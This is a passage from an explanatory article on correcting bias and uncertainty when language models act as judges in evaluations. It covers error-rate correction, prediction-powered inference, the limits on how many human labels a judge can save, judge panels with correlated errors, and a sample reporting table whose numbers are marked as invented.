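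Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven current judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough. But GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, where the judge's task was easier.

They also say that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed win rate in their example is 30%, which for this judge means a true win rate of zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. For an even contest, the formula requires about 640 labels, compared with about 385 for a survey of people without a judge.

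Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena for six models. They used 10% of the votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates, then corrected its win rates on the remaining 90%. Over 100 random splits, the bias, or average error, fell to nearly zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

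Such wide intervals can turn a correct ranking into an incorrect one. The table shows how often each method ranked all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used to estimate error rates | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

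For GPT-4.1, the noise from a small labelled set did more harm than the judge's bias. A larger set reversed that result.

### Reusing error rates can reverse a close result

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the labelled set contains a different share of true wins from the test set, provided that q1 and q0 stay the same. But a judge's error rates can change with the answers it compares, so rates measured for one method may not hold for another. A judge that favours length, for instance, will mistake more losses for wins when the tested method writes long answers.

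Suppose method A has a true win rate of 52% against some baseline and method B has 48%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.7 for B, whose outputs are wordier. The judge reports 56.4% for A and 58.8% for B. If a researcher corrects both with A's error rates, A gets its true rate of 52.0%, but B gets 55.4%. B is actually 4 points behind A, but it appears to lead by 2.4 points before the correction and by 3.4 points after it.

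The wrong lead grew because the correction divides by q0 + q1 − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, so a poor judge gives a small divisor, which magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table gives its estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

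| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a result that was already in the wrong direction much more extreme, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for Qwen and Gemma removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave −21.8 points.

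These scores are accuracies, but the same formula applies to win rates. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference in J with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against sharing error rates across models.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because two sets of error rates can have the same J but different biases. On maths questions, where the two models were practically level, J was similar for both, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. For example, J is 0.6 both when q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7 and when both are 0.8, but the measured win rate between two equal methods is 60% in the first case and 50% in the second.

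### Adding a measured difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without estimating separate error rates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

θ = judge's average on the unlabelled comparisons + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge gives the tested method a win rate of 60% on 3,000 comparisons without human labels. On another 200 with human labels, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 52%, so the judge overrates it by 9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 51%. The correction works with averages of any numbers, so a tie can count as ½, with a win as 1 and a loss as 0, for both the people and the judge.

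A weighted version, PPI++, limits the influence of a poor judge:

θ = people's average on the labelled comparisons + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled ones − judge's average on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

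The table compares the methods for an even contest, given 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge with q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.7.

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Correction with error rates | 8.9 |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0 |
| PPI++, best λ | 5.5 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered methods have the smaller variance. In this example, they have the advantage because they also use the labels as direct evidence of who won, while the error-rate formula uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates.

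Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled comparisons to be representative of the test comparisons. If people prefer the tested method in 50% of the test comparisons but only 25% of the labelled ones, the same judge overstates the win rate by 10 points on the test comparisons and 20 points on the labelled ones. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 20 points and estimate a win rate of 40% instead of 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula because it avoids this problem.

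A paper that compares a new method with a baseline can easily avoid the problem by drawing the labelled comparisons at random from the test itself. Prediction-powered inference is then the better choice, and each baseline needs new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, with an extension for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than others.

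No correction fully makes up for a very poor judge. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ with Mistral Large correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. However many verdicts the judge gives, it can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

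1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 200 labels give the precision of 400. The limit applies to two-way verdicts, to labelled comparisons drawn at random, and to every method whose estimate is right on average. For an even contest in which the judge is equally good at recognising wins and losses, the formula gives these factors:

| Judge's agreement with people | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
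| 70% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

If GPT-4 agrees with humans 70% of the time, as it did on the closest MT-Bench pairs, adding its judgments to 200 human labels would give at most the precision of 238 human labels alone. The gain is small, and researchers most need precision in close comparisons.

Their best-known result is that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score. This applies when a judge marks exam questions less accurately than the tested model answers them. It also applies when a model wins 90% of its comparisons under a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time. It doesn't apply when a method wins 55% under the same judge, although the general formula still does.

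In practice, the savings were smaller still, with the factor below 2 for each of the six MT-Bench models that GPT-4 judged. Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task. For example, the limit rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helped somewhat in tests on multiple-choice questions.

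High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that always picks the same method can agree with people often, but its constant verdicts contain no information about where people disagree with it. The kind of error matters more than the agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time and made its mistakes at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly. Real judges with about 80% accuracy distorted the rankings because their errors affected some models more than others.

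### Do panels of judges help?

A majority vote among several judges might correct for bias without any human labels, because most of their mistakes should cancel if the mistakes are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people.

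Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. With the same φ, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because people disagree on many of the dataset's items. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

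The result also held for choosing the better of two answers. On RewardBench pairs, the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge (95.5%). Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy didn't help. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either, since each of the three most similar pairs of judges in the main test came from two different companies.

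A panel of judges is useful when a researcher has no human labels to show which judge is best, because a majority vote protects against having picked a bad one. A panel also dilutes self-preference if only one member favours its own answers. But if every judge overstates the same method's win rate by 10 points, their average will also be 10 points too high.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, go further and train judges' scores to agree. Their system, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, starts from Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

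K × (result − expected result)

where K controls the size of the change. In ordinary Elo, K is fixed. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to soften the judge's verdict. The network sees embeddings of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which can reveal that a judge is favouring text like its own. Training pulls each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges, without human labels.

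Zhang and colleagues tested UDA with ten models that judged one another on 100 new prompts, then compared the ratings with human ones.

| Ratings | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, average for one judge | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA, average for one judge | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

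UDA made individual judges more consistent and more accurate, but a plain average of their ordinary ratings matched human judgments even better. In the version without the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another most closely but matched human judgments less well than before any correction, so agreement between judges is not evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for wordy answers.

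Only evidence from outside the panel can reveal a bias that its judges share. It is therefore sensible to combine the panel with human labels, using the panel's average verdict as the automated prediction in prediction-powered inference and the labels to measure the panel's errors.

### What a usable report contains

The table shows what a paper could print for one comparison. The numbers are invented.

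| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, date, settings and full prompt |
| Verdicts on 1,000 prompts, each judged in both orders | 460 wins, 170 ties, 370 losses |
| Ties caused by contradictory verdicts | 110 of the 170 |
| Score with ties as half a win | 54.5%, interval 52% to 57% |
| Average length | 118 words, against 84 for the baseline |
| Human labels on 200 random prompts | People give 51.0%, the judge 55.5% |
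| Corrected score | 50%, interval 43% to 56% |
| Embedding distance between 16 answers per prompt | 0.31, against 0.46 for the baseline |

The usual win–tie rate for this method would be 63%. Counting ties as half a win reduces it to 54.5%, which still looks like a small but clear lead. The human labels remove the lead: the judge was 4.5 points too generous on the prompts that people also judged. The length figures suggest a possible reason. (The corrected interval assumes that people and the judge differ by half a point on 24% of the labelled prompts and by a full point on 10%.)

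Fiedler's checklist includes details that a table like this can easily omit. A paper should report which correction it used, where the labels came from, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and which sources of uncertainty its intervals include. If J is low or differs between methods, the authors should weaken their claim rather than look for a correction that gives a better number.

The paper should also say whose preferences the labels represent. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth, but people often disagree. Before collecting labels, a researcher should decide whether to estimate a method's share of individual votes or its share of majority verdicts. The researcher can estimate the first by asking one randomly chosen person about each prompt, and the second by asking several.

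A team that can't afford human labels can still publish the counts, the lengths and every answer with its verdicts, so that others can add labels later. It should then claim only that a particular judge preferred the new method, not that people would prefer it.

The last row of the table requires a separate experiment in which both methods answer each prompt several times. Here the new method matches its baseline on quality, but its answers are noticeably less varied.
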